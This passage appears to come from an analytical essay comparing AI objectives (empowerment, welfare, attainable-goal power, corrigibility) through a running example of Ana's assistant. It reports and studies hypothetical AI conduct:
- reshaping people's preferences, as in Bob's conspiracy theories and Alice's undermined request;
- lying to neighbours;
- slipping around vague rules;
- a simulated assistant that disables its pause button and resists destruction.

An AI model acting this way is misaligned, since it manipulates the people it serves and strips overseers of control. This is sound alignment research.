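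Cannell suggested an AI that maximises people's empowerment in 2048, when he imagines they might be able to upload their minds, and does not care how they use it in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this AI would not have the problem he had raised, since it would have no reason to prepare people in advance for a life of never using their empowerment. This is Cannell's best answer, but it does not solve the problem for the years before 2048. The assistant in the table above also has a fixed date, tomorrow, and it gains 1.5 bits by changing what Ana does today.

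Cannell would then replace the single date with a continuous schedule, using a learned discount rate and a learned model of short-term values. Suppose Ana wants to spend her bonus on a week of cello lessons by the sea, and the assistant adds v bits to its score if she does. Persuading her not to go is then worth 0.5 × (3 − v) bits to the assistant. It still gains by putting her off if v is below 3, but gains by making her keener if v is above 3. Only when v is exactly 3 does it have no stake in what she wants. Adding a second thing to maximise therefore changes which way the assistant would push her, and a mistake in the learned model gives it a reason to influence her.

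Byrnes welcomed the addition but doubted that empowerment would then contribute much. He thought that if the learned part were good enough, an AI could aim at human flourishing and give people power because that usually helps them flourish.

### Whether she must still be Ana

Cannell's remaining protection is identity, the requirement that the assistant still recognise Ana in its forecasts. Steiner called this the most serious of Cannell's points and accepted it as a reasonable way to build the system. But he objected that a maximiser would pick the most powerful of all the future people who still pass as Ana, whether or not the test captures what she cares about in herself.

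Suppose the test accepts anyone with Ana's memories who would spend her bonus at least 30 per cent of the time. The score is 4 − 3p, where p is the chance that she spends, so the highest score the test allows is 3.1 bits, at p = 0.3. The test stops the assistant from turning her into someone who spends 10 per cent of the time, but the assistant will still change her until she spends only 30 per cent of the time.

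The test's result then depends largely on which version of Ana it uses for comparison. If it compares her each year with herself a year earlier and allows a shift of five percentage points, the assistant can bring her from 0.6 to 0.1 in ten years without failing the test. Comparing her with herself as she is today would stop that drift, but it would also penalise changes she made for good reasons of her own, such as saving more after the birth of a child.

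Cannell reasonably replies that any successful scheme needs a cautious idea of who its beneficiaries are, because an AI could otherwise satisfy almost any objective by redefining who they are. An AI told to serve people's values could change the people until their values were easy to serve. The need for an identity test therefore doesn't count against empowerment in particular. But an empowering AI would still rely on that test, rather than on the empowerment measure, to protect Ana's aims, and empowerment was originally attractive because it seemed to make a detailed account of her values unnecessary.

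Cannell would also rely on Ana's power over the AI. A veto would help if she noticed what was happening and still minded. But an option counts in full towards potential empowerment even if she never uses it, so the assistant could score well by giving her the veto and making sure she didn't want to use it.

### Advice and manipulation

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write a rule that forbids an AI from manipulating people. People don't have settled goals for the distant future, and they work out what they want partly by talking to others. They tend to call a conversation counsel or manipulation depending on whether they like its effect. He found no definition in the research literature that reliably separates the two.

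One stopgap he discusses, from Max Harms, is to penalise the AI for any difference between a person's values and what those values would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms acknowledges that this would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. A large enough penalty would stop Ana's assistant from talking her out of the week by the sea, but it might also stop the assistant from mentioning a book that would lead her to care about something new.

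Byrnes's deeper worry is that an AI with a definite goal will gradually get around a vague rule. If the rule blocks one route to the goal, the AI may find the nearest route that is still allowed. For example, an AI required to respect social norms could respect them at every step while the norms slowly shift to suit its goal. Byrnes is unsure how serious this would be. Some commenters thought he was too pessimistic, and one suggested that an AI built to follow instructions could ask its users to settle doubtful cases. That might work well for a single conversation, but it is less secure over decades, because the AI will have been influencing the views of the users it asks.

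Cannell joined that discussion too, more than three years after his original essay, and conceded more than he had before. He wrote that manipulating people could sometimes be the best way for an AI that maximised human empowerment to increase their long-term potential. He said that every approach to alignment faces this trade-off, and that parents face it with their children. Parents steer their children towards habits that will give them more choices later, and most people approve. But parents usually hope that their children will one day use those choices, whereas an assistant that scored Ana's power afresh every year would not aim for her to use them.

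## The case that a welfare-maximising AI would make people easier to please

An assistant that maximised Ana's welfare would let her use the ticket. The trip would add to her welfare because she enjoyed it, because she had wanted to go or because travel is good for her, depending on the account of welfare, whereas an unused ticket would add nothing. Her cello evenings would count too, even though they carried no information. The assistant would still help her save for old age, but it would have no bias towards hoarding.

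A welfare target would also justify some changes that people ask for. People see a therapist, take a course or enter a clinic partly to want different things. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) notes that changing people for the better may be the main point of a therapy chatbot or a teaching assistant. In one of its examples, Charlie starts out attached to unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served only his original preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) adds that public health workers already treat preferences that come from addiction or misinformation as things to change. If Ana smoked and wanted to stop, a welfare-maximising assistant would have good reason to help her lose the craving.

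The difficulty is that its score can rise in just the same way when it removes a want she would rather have kept.

### When changing the want is cheaper than meeting it

The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in *If We Succeed* (2022) that a machine serving someone's preferences might subtly alter the person's surroundings and so gradually mould those preferences to be easier to satisfy. He compared this to the way culture and propaganda lead people to comply with whoever already holds power. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argued that algorithms that choose posts to maximise clicks will learn to make users more predictable, instead of just adjusting to what users like.

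Suppose Ana wants to play well enough to join a string quartet. That would take years of lessons, and she might never become good enough. The assistant could instead persuade her, over a few weeks, that playing alone at home is all she needs. Either way she ends up with what she wants, so a score based on satisfaction is the same, but persuasion takes less time and money.

Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which the AI works against an explicit request. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. In training, the assistant has learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than constantly encouraging them to eat well. So it soothes her worries, and she ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied. She approves of what happened, though she might have been horrified by it when she made the request.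 Kanwal and Tran make the general point that a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish an AI that respects people's agency from one that gets their agreement by shaping what they want.

Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. This would prevent many mistakes, but he lists changing preferences among the problems it leaves open. Carroll and his co-authors find that an AI can gain by changing how a person rates things even if it knows exactly how the person would rate everything and how those ratings could change, so better knowledge alone would not be enough to solve the problem.

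### What each account of welfare rewards

If welfare is happiness, the most direct way to raise the score is to change how people feel. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, uses the example of a government that puts a happiness drug in the water supply. Ana's assistant might do something milder, such as keeping bad news from her until she has filled in her weekly mood rating. A convinced hedonist would object that this changes the measurement and not her happiness, but could accept the drug if the happiness were real and lasting. Treatment for depression shows that changing how someone feels can be exactly what they need. Tasioulas replies that people can receive pleasure passively, whereas a good life consists mainly of engaging successfully in worthwhile activities.

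If welfare is getting what one wants, the assistant gains by replacing Ana's wants with ones that are easier to satisfy, or by giving her additional easy ones. Parfit imagined an offer to make someone addicted to an injected drug that brings no pleasure but is always available, so that the person wakes each morning with a strong desire for it and satisfies it at once. A theory that simply adds up satisfied desires implies that the addiction improves the person's life. Parfit's remedy was to count only people's preferences about how their lives go as a whole, and few people would choose a life of daily injections. This is a good philosophical answer, but it is harder to apply to an assistant, because an AI able to change Ana's small wants may also be able to change her view of what a good life would be.

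Tasioulas raises the related objection that people's preferences may have adapted to oppressive circumstances. Someone who has given up hope of fair pay may be satisfied with very little. An assistant that could not raise her pay would score higher by helping her give up hope.

An assistant that followed an objective list theory of welfare would gain nothing just by lowering Ana's ambitions, but it might press the listed goods on her. If achievement had a high weight, the assistant might enter her for cello exams that would spoil her evenings, or steer her towards something she is better at. It would also have a reason to make her want these things, because people are easier to help when they cooperate.

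A list of goods can include protection against such pressure. Tasioulas values autonomy and taking part in decisions, and an assistant that counted these would score lower for pressuring Ana. But he also denies that there is always one best way to balance different goods. A developer who weights each item to give the assistant something to maximise has therefore already partly decided what kind of person Ana should be.

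### A model in which the person can change

To calculate when an AI would gain by influencing what a person wants, we need a model in which that influence can happen. The usual model of a planning AI, a Markov decision process, consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps. The reward function stays the same throughout.

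The dynamic-reward model of Carroll and colleagues adds a set of cognitive states, written θ. Each one has its own reward function, R_θ, which represents how the person would rate a step while in that frame of mind. The transition rule now covers the person as well as the world:

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

This gives the probability of the next state s and the next cognitive state θ, given the present ones and the AI's action a. An action can therefore change the standard the person uses to judge later steps. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's ratings, so it may cover her mood and beliefs as well as what she wants.

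Somebody must then decide which of the person's successive standards should score each step. Carroll and his co-authors compare eight answers. The closest to maximising satisfaction as people experience it is real-time reward, which scores each step by the standard the person holds at that moment:

U_RT = Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time does roughly this, because each click reflects the user's state of mind when it happens.

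The model also makes the idea of an influence incentive exact. Let π be the AI's policy, π_noop the policy of always doing nothing, and ξ^θ the sequence of cognitive states the person goes through. The AI influences the person if

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

In words, the AI's policy changes the probabilities of the person's states of mind, compared with doing nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy does this. The definition does not depend on intentions, so it covers side effects, and it covers good influence as well as bad. Its weak point is the comparison with doing nothing, which the paper acknowledges is hard to specify in practice. For example, it is unclear what doing nothing would be for an assistant that already runs Ana's calendar and answers her mail.

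An AI could make someone easier to please by changing which tasks they do. The paper describes a variant of the video game *Overcooked* in which a person and a robot make soup. Each soup needs three onions and one plate and is worth 25 points. The person also gets θ points of enjoyment for each onion they deliver and 1 − θ for each plate. Doing a job makes them like it more, so each onion moves θ halfway towards 1. Someone who cares only about plates can get 1 point of enjoyment per soup, while someone who cares only about onions can get 3. A robot maximising real-time reward would therefore gain by blocking the plates until the person gave up and carried onions instead. Three onions would take θ from 0 to 0.875. This is a thought experiment, but real people often come to like what they regularly do.

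### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. In his original state, Bob rates doing nothing at +10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he rates being shown another at +100 and doing nothing at −100.

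If the AI always leaves Bob alone, the total is 10H. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, it loses 100 at the first step, when the original Bob is still judging, and gains 100 at every later step, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200.

| Horizon (steps) | Always leave Bob alone | Always influence him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

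When the AI plans at least three steps ahead, it does better by influencing Bob. Every optimal plan then turns him into a conspiracy theorist, although he starts out strongly against it.

One defence of real-time reward is to accept this result. If the numbers are correct, Bob gains far more satisfaction than he loses, and people may object only because they dislike conspiracy theories. But this defence assumes that satisfaction adds up over time and that 100 points from the original Bob are worth the same as 100 from the conspiracy theorist. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. It would not help for the original Bob to give a much lower score to being influenced because he minds it so much. If he may adjust his score to get his way, the conspiracy theorist may raise his in reply, and they could go on like this indefinitely.

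Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same structure and scores as Bob's, but in which many people would favour influence. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She resents the nudges at first, but is glad of them once she has some energy. If it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to influence Bob, the difference must lie in something the scores do not include. This counts against any general rule based on the scores alone, including a rule against all influence.

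In another of their examples, the person prefers the AI to do nothing both before and after being influenced. The original person rates doing nothing at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the influenced person rates them at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns a total of 50, but influencing the person at every step except the last earns 185, because the influenced person gives both options 20 more points. A hedonist could defend the change if those points represent greater happiness, but nobody is better off if the person is only giving higher ratings for the same experience. An assistant that maximised Ana's mood ratings could therefore raise its score by teaching her to rate her mood more generously.

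### When a lasting change pays

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that the result does not depend on Bob's particular numbers. The theorem assumes that the model has finitely many states and actions, and that the outcome of every action is certain. It also assumes that the person has only two possible cognitive states, the original θ₀ and a changed θ₁, and that the change is permanent and happens only if the AI takes a particular action in a state it can reach.

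Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step over an endless future, if the AI follows policy π from state s with the person in cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state, s₁ the state just after the change, and π₀ any policy that never causes the change. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε above zero,

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π₀. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. In other words, if the AI can keep the changed person even slightly more satisfied in the long run than it could ever keep the original person, a sufficiently far-sighted AI will change them.

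The proof relies on the AI having to make the change only once. The satisfaction lost during the change is fixed, however large it is, while the extra satisfaction afterwards adds up with every step and eventually exceeds the loss. Suppose the best the assistant can do for Ana as she is now is a satisfaction of 6 out of 10 each week. It could spend ten weeks talking her out of the quartet, during which her satisfaction would fall to 3, and then keep her at 7. She loses 30 points in total over the ten weeks and gains 1 in each later week, so changing her gives a higher total satisfaction over any horizon longer than 40 weeks.

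The theorem's conclusion is certain partly because it assumes the AI's influence is permanent, but an AI can benefit from temporary influence too. Bob goes back to his old self as soon as the AI stops, so the theorem does not cover him, but the AI still gains by showing him one conspiracy theory after another.

The condition about long-run satisfaction matters more. If the assistant could meet Ana's present wants completely, and her satisfaction could not go above 10, it would have nothing to gain by changing them. A very capable AI might be in this position for many ordinary wants, and might find it easier to make people richer than to make them thrifty. But no assistant could meet every want. Only one entrant can win a competition, and nobody can guarantee that a particular person will return someone's love. A more capable AI might also be better at changing wants, and it would have the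 most reason to change the ones it could not meet.

### Longer and shorter horizons

Changing the AI's horizon has three effects, two of which favour keeping it short, as the theorem might suggest. First, a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes thirty steps to talk Ana out of the quartet, an AI trained on twenty-step episodes can't learn to do it. Second, a longer horizon allows more time for the gains from influence to exceed the losses, as in Bob's case.

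The remaining effect favours a long planning horizon, because some influence is attractive at first and harmful later. In the paper's example, a clickbait headline gets more engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations and less satisfied with them afterwards. An AI that considers only the next step will always choose clickbait for a user who still trusts it. With a horizon of two steps, it offers real news first and clickbait last, when there is no later step for the lost trust to affect. If it instead replans at every step, always looking at least two steps ahead, it never reaches a last step and keeps offering real news.

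According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its tests were successful. They warn that the same change could make other strategies worthwhile, such as encouraging addiction, which takes longer to establish. They also construct a case in which influence is worthwhile only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps, because its benefits gradually wear off. A kind of influence that is worthwhile at one horizon may therefore not be worthwhile at a longer one.

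It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time, always the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and its developers keep retraining it on the results. Under ideal conditions, this produces the same policy as planning for the whole session. A developer could therefore build a system that looks short-sighted but has long-range influence. The paper notes that real recommenders are messier and that nobody has established how much this weakens the effect.

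Kanwal and Tran suggest maximising people's well-being while constraining how the AI may change them, instead of limiting its horizon. One constraint limits conflict between a person's momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. Another limits how much the person, looking back at the end, would wish things had gone differently. These would rule out some crude manipulation, but neither would be enough alone. Ana would feel less conflict if she gave up hope of the quartet, and a contented conspiracy theorist might look back without regret. Kanwal and Tran intend other constraints to guard against manipulation more directly, and present their proposal as a sketch for others to develop.

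### The ambitious saver and the contented homebody

Empowerment and satisfaction can both reward an AI for changing Ana, but usually in different directions. Suppose the assistant could leave her as she is, make her an ambitious saver who always wants more, or make her content with free pleasures at home. The figures here are invented to show the contrast:

| Ana's wants | Options next year | Empowerment | Satisfaction out of 10 |
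|---|---|---|---|
| As they are now | 8 | 3 bits | 6 |
| Ambitious and thrifty | 32 | 5 bits | 4 |
| Content with free pleasures | 4 | 2 bits | 9 |

An assistant that maximised Ana's future power would favour the saver over Ana as she is, even though the saver is the least satisfied of the three. If it maximised satisfaction instead, it would favour the woman who stays at home, even though she can do the least.

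Maximising empowerment and maximising welfare don't always conflict. Someone with inexpensive tastes spends little, so if she keeps working she may become both powerful and content. Russell notes that a machine that knew nothing about a person's preferences would still begin by expanding what she could do, so the early help might look much the same under either target. An AI with either target would also tend to discourage expensive wants that bring neither lasting power nor much satisfaction for the money.

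The two assistants would probably treat Ana's cello playing differently. Playing badly at home costs almost nothing and pleases her, so an assistant that maximised satisfaction would probably protect her Tuesday evenings. It would be more likely to work against her hope of playing well, which is expensive and may end in disappointment. An assistant that maximised empowerment might support that hope if pursuing it brought her skills and useful friends, but would otherwise favour spending Tuesdays on a course or overtime.

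The targets also differ in how Ana's wants affect the score. Potential empowerment depends on her wants only through what she later does, so a want that never affects her actions makes no difference, whereas satisfaction depends on her wants directly. Suppose she wishes her late father could hear her play. The wish doesn't change what she does, so an assistant that maximised her potential empowerment would have no reason to interfere with it. But the wish goes unfulfilled every week, which lowers the share of her wants that are satisfied. An assistant that maximised that share could prevent this only by making the wish fade.

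## The case for a different target

An assistant that maximised Ana's future power would tend to make her thriftier, and one that maximised her satisfaction would tend to make her easier to please. Several researchers accept both worries and conclude that the AI needs a different objective. Heitzig and Potham offer the most detailed alternative, in which the AI still empowers people but power is measured by the goals a person could attain.

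### Counting attainable goals

The proposal begins with a list of goals that someone might have. A goal is a set of states of the world that would count as success, such as every state in which Ana plays in a string quartet. The assistant has a model of how the world works and another of how Ana would behave, including her mistakes and habits, if she held each goal on the list. It does not try to learn which goals she actually holds.

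For each goal, the assistant calculates C, the discounted chance that Ana would attain it if she tried. C is 1 once she has attained the goal. Until then,

C(now) = γ × the expected value of C at the next step

where γ is a discount factor. If she would have an even chance of joining a quartet in three years' time, and γ is 0.95 a year, C is 0.5 × 0.95³, or about 0.43.

Her individual power combines these chances:

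I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over all the goals on the list

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives extra weight to goals Ana can attain reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If she could attain any of eight goals for certain, she would have 3 bits, the same as under the empowerment formula. If she had only an even chance of attaining whichever goal she chose, each goal would contribute a quarter and she would have 1 bit. If a lottery picked one of the eight whatever she did, she would have −3 bits, whereas her empowerment would be zero.

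The result depends heavily on which goals are on the list. Suppose again that Ana can either veto one of eight cities or boost one to a 30 per cent chance. If each of the eight goals is to live in a particular city, the boost scores higher, at about −0.5 bits compared with about −2.6 for the veto. If each goal is to live anywhere except a particular city, the veto scores higher, at 3 bits compared with about 2.7 for the boost. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort the measure by splitting some goals into many more variations than others. Listing every setting of ten light switches as a separate goal would bring back the problem that the switches caused for empowerment.

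The next step combines the power of different people:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people

A larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. When ξ is 1, no gain to one other person who starts with 1 bit can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options. The assistant then combines P over time and over possible futures into a long-term score, L:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^t 2^(−ηP_t))^ρ]

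Here E is the average over possible futures, and γ_r is the assistant's own discount factor. Each moment adds a penalty that is large when people have little power, so giving them a lot of power later cannot easily make up for leaving them with very little now. The settings η and ρ control how strongly the assistant avoids uneven power over time and uncertain outcomes.

Finally, the assistant maximises this score only softly. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power it expects after that action, in bits. If β is 1, an action worth one more bit is twice as likely. Heitzig and Potham prefer soft maximisation because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and full maximisation could drive those to bad extremes. This weakens the pressure on Ana but doesn't remove it. If the assistant could only persuade her to save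 or leave her alone, and persuading her were worth 1.5 bits more, it would persuade her 74 per cent of the time with β at 1, and 98 per cent of the time with β at 4.

### Menus, confirmations and promises

Heitzig and Potham prove several results about how this assistant would behave in small, invented situations. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer Ana as many options as possible, but theirs would offer fewer because people make more mistakes with a long menu. The best number of options is about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where b measures how reliably she picks what she wants. If b and ζ are both 2, that is about six. She would still get the option she wanted only about 60 per cent of the time, so a designer who cared more about mistakes would need a higher ζ.

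The assistant would also sometimes ask for confirmation before it obeyed. In one example, a person answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time and each step of delay brings a 1 per cent loss. The best policy is to ask her to confirm her order once, which gives a C of 0.964, compared with about 0.89 if the assistant acts on her first order and 0.958 if it asks her to confirm twice.

This calculation assumes that the assistant maximises only Ana's present power. If it also counted her later power, it would have another reason to delay an irreversible act, since she keeps the choice until it acts. But it could not refuse forever, because if it would never book a trip to Lisbon, she would be unable to go and would have less power today. This assistant is better than the one that never let her use her ticket, but it would still score higher if she didn't ask to go.

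The assistant would also make binding promises about its own behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the work, Heitzig and Potham strengthen this incentive by having the assistant model people as expecting the worst action it hasn't ruled out, an assumption they admit is unrealistic. A promise never to discuss how Ana spends her evenings would protect her from persuasion, but the proof shows only that the assistant would promise to do whatever it would have done anyway to maximise her power.

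### Whether it would change Ana's goals or her habits

Because all the goals on the list count equally, the assistant loses its most direct incentive to change what Ana wants. Suppose six of ten equally weighted goals would lead her to spend her bonus. The assistant then forecasts a 60 per cent chance that she will spend it, whatever she really wants. Talking her out of wanting a week by the sea would not change the forecast, so it would not raise the score.

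Habits are different, because the assistant's model of her behaviour includes them. Suppose Ana acts on her goal half the time and out of habit the other half, and the list has only two goals, spending the bonus and saving it. As before, she will have 4 bits tomorrow if she saves and 1 bit if she spends. With ζ at 2, the other settings at 1 and no discounting, the scores are:

| Ana's habit | Chance that she spends | Power today | Long-term score |
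|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 75% | 0.32 bits | −0.25 bits |
| Saving | 25% | 0.32 bits | 0.04 bits |
| None, so she always acts on her goal | 50% | 1 bit | 0.36 bits |

The assistant does best here by freeing her from habit, which helps her do whatever she wants. This is a real advantage of the measure, but it depends on the short horizon. If the effects of her choice lasted three days instead of one, the habit of saving would score highest, and the effects of saving usually last for years. A change of goal could matter in the same way if it had lasting effects on her skills or routines and the assistant's model recorded them.

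Treating all goals alike also makes goals nobody holds count as much as the cello. If the list had a thousand goals, all within Ana's reach, permanently losing the cello would lower her score by about 0.0014 bits, the same as losing the chance to arrange her books by colour. The measure therefore does little to prevent crowding out, but it does more for recovery, because her ability to play still counts after she has stopped wanting to. Heitzig and Potham also suggest making the assistant plan for a small chance that it will break down, which would discourage it from letting people become too dependent on it.

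They propose a middle ground in which the assistant gradually learns what people want and gives more weight to likely goals. This would make the assistant more useful, but could bring back the incentive to make people easier to please. Suppose Ana has a C of 0.2 for joining a quartet and 1 for playing happily at home. If the assistant is 90 per cent sure she wants the quartet, the weighted sum of C² is 0.136. If it persuades her to prefer playing at home, and becomes 90 per cent sure of that, the sum is 0.904. Her measured power rises by about 2.7 bits, although she can't do anything she couldn't do before.

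Heitzig and Potham admit several drawbacks, including that the assistant might give people false beliefs about one another. If each of Ana's neighbours would pay towards a new roof only if the others did, the assistant could get the roof built by telling each of them that the rest had paid. They suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the assistant believes about it. That would discourage this kind of lie, but it wouldn't discourage the assistant from giving Ana true but selective advice about her pension.

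### An AI that aims only to be correctable

Heitzig and Potham's assistant would usually let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, since they would then lose its help for good. In one of their simulations, it also disables the pause button if it expects people to press it more than about one time in eleven. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that people's ability to correct an AI should not depend on such a calculation. He proposes an AI whose only goal is to empower a person to correct it. Another goal, such as curing cancer, would give it reasons to resist correction, according to Wilbin's summary of an interview with Harms.

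Harms's attempt at a formula starts with a measure of how much a person's actions express her values. Let v be a way of valuing outcomes. Then, in simplified form:

power = E[v(outcome) if her action comes from v] − E[v(outcome) if her action comes from other values]

He imagines a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time. If her servants bring what she orders 70 per cent of the time, her power is about 31. If they always bring it, her power is about 57. If they ignore her orders and read her wishes from her body language, she gets pizza every time, but her power is zero because her orders make no difference. An assistant that gave Ana everything she wanted without waiting to be asked would fail this test, although it would score highly on a measure of satisfied wants.

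Harms averages this power over a fixed range of possible values, with more weight on simple ones. If he had used a forecast of the person's actual values, the AI could have raised its score by making them more random. A fixed range removes that incentive, but it only makes the AI indifferent to her values. Harms says that an AI aiming only to increase her power would reshape them completely if that helped. He therefore adds the comparison that Byrnes discusses, multiplying the gain in power by how similar her values are to what they would be if the AI did nothing.

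Multiplying penalises influence but does not rule it out. On one measure of similarity that Harms suggests, changing Ana's chance of wanting to spend her bonus from 0.6 to 0.1 multiplies the score by about 0.58. The AI would still get a higher score by making this change if the change increased the power term by more than about 73 per cent.

The comparison with doing nothing would also discourage the AI from protecting someone against manipulation by others, as a commenter pointed out. If a betting company would have hooked Ana without the AI's help, keeping her free of gambling would count as changing her values. Harms agreed, and added that the AI might even manipulate people on behalf of whoever would otherwise have done so. His partial remedy is to compare her values with what they would be if the AI paused only for the present moment. The AI could then defend her, but a series of small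 changes might escape notice, as could also happen with a test that compared Ana each year with herself a year earlier.

Another commenter suggested giving each instruction a budget of acceptable influence. If Ana asked for a philosophy lesson, the AI could influence her about as much as an ordinary lesson would. Harms liked the idea but worried about how an AI might use the budget. For instance, it might let a propagandist influence her in exchange for resources. The discussion also considered someone who wants to want to exercise but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his brain. Harms thinks the AI should follow his instructions rather than act on that wish, even if his mistrust is unjustified. This approach would protect Ana from an assistant that was sure it knew better, but it would also deny her some changes she would welcome.

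Hoarding becomes a problem again when the AI gives equal weight to a person's power at every moment. Harms found that such an AI might refuse to use up resources because the person might want them later. He then put most of the weight on the present, which lets Ana spend her bonus when she asks to but gives the AI less reason to protect what she may want at sixty.

Harms later withdrew the formula because its second term subtracts how well things go when a person's action matches the values that the AI sees in her. An AI that could recognise a match could raise its score by making the world terrible whenever it saw one, and obeying only when it saw a mismatch. People's actions usually match their values, so the AI would usually make the world terrible. Harms reported that nobody who had read the work seemed to have noticed the problem.

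The failure of one formula does not refute the target, and Harms still favours it. He had always thought it better to train an AI on carefully chosen examples than on his mathematics. But he calls the plan "extremely dangerous", according to Wilbin's summary, and would prefer to slow the development of AI. For Ana, the plan's main advantage is that it makes crowding out less likely. An assistant that mostly waits for her instructions has little reason to fill her Tuesdays, though she could still fill them herself by asking for too much overtime. The proposal rightly prohibits reshaping but does not give a workable definition of it. Ana could tell the assistant to stop at any time, but she would not recover her old skill by doing so.

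### Protecting options from small nudges

Even an honest assistant that tries to do what Ana intends could narrow her life, because its recommendations help to form her intentions. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI should therefore preserve people's long-term agency as a separate objective. By agency they mean the future availability of options that lead to well-being. They measure it as

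F = Σ f(g), summed over the person's available goals

where f reflects both how much a goal would contribute to long-term well-being and how able the person is to achieve it. Goals that do nobody any good drop out, so the light switches cause no trouble. But somebody has to decide how much each goal contributes, as with an objective list theory of welfare. As a practical start, they suggest checking an AI's actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to rest and leisure.

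Mitelut and colleagues worry that a large gain in one goal could outweigh the complete loss of another, so they multiply the remaining value of any goal that has lost value by a penalty weight. As written, this doesn't work, because a goal that is lost completely has no remaining value to reduce. Suppose Ana's career, her travels and the cello are each worth 4, for a total of 12, and the penalty weight is one half. If a plan raises her career to 10 and halves the cello, it scores 15 with the penalty and 16 without it. If it raises her career to 10 and ends the cello, it scores 14 either way. Both plans beat leaving her alone. Subtracting three points for every point lost would rule out both, and would be closer to what they intend.

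Their simulations show how options can disappear even if nobody intends it. A simulated person repeatedly chooses at random among four actions, which pay 1, 4, 10 and 100 with chances of 100, 25, 10 and 1 per cent. All four are worth 1 on average. An AI that watches and keeps updating its estimates still favours some actions over others, on average rating them best 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent of the time, respectively. Its estimates for the riskier actions vary more, so they are more often the highest or lowest.

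In the next simulation, the values the person places on four equally good actions drift at random, with no AI involved. After 10,000 steps, the person still chooses all four about equally often. A second version adds an AI that recommends the action it rates highest and slightly raises that action's value to the person. The increase is 1/200 the size of the random drift, yet the person ends up choosing only one of the four actions.

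Small nudges can do this because they add up, whereas random changes largely cancel. After 10,000 steps, nudges in one direction have moved the person the length of 50 drift steps, while random drift would typically have moved them about 100. The two effects are then of similar size, and the nudges keep pushing the same way. The simulated person also earned more reward with the AI than without it, so measured satisfaction would have risen.

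Mitelut and colleagues tried two remedies. Basing the AI's recommendations on the person's original values reduced the loss of options but did not prevent it. A hard limit on how far the AI could change the value of any option preserved options much better. They call this result trivial because the limit directly forbids the damage. It also does not test their formula for agency.

The simulations also assume that recommendations change what people value, so they can't establish how strongly real recommendations do. The AI does not plan to change anyone and has no influence incentive in the sense used here, but it still changes the person's preferences. That makes the simulations relevant to ordinary recommender systems and suggests that removing the incentive might not be enough. The published version, *Position* (2024), is more cautious than the preprint and says only that preserving agency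 "may need to be separated and explicitly optimized for".

Of the proposals here, this one addresses crowding out most directly, because an assistant would lose points for pushing the cello out of Ana's life. A limit on changes to her values would also restrain reshaping. But a strict limit could hold her to interests she would otherwise have outgrown, and neither the formula nor the limit includes a way for her to regain an option she has lost.

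### Where the short term ends

Cannell's remedy, in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* and his comments on it, is to combine long-term empowerment with learned short-term values. If the learned model of those values were accurate, this combined target would let Ana keep her Tuesday evenings as well as enjoy a good dinner.

Suppose the assistant scores pleasure up to a fixed date and power afterwards. A holiday the week before that date counts as a pleasure, while the same holiday a week later counts only for any power it brings or uses up. Changing gradually from one standard to the other would remove the sudden jump, but a designer would still have to decide how gradual to make the change and how many bits of power a good holiday is worth.

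A deeper difficulty is that people value some distant things for their own sake. If Ana practises for eight years, she may join a quartet and play in it for the rest of her life. With a boundary at two years, the learned model covers only two years of scales, and the empowerment measure counts eight years in which she could have been earning, so neither includes the value to her of playing in the quartet. Moving the boundary to fifteen years would include some of that value, but the learned model would then have to predict what she will value in fifteen years, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

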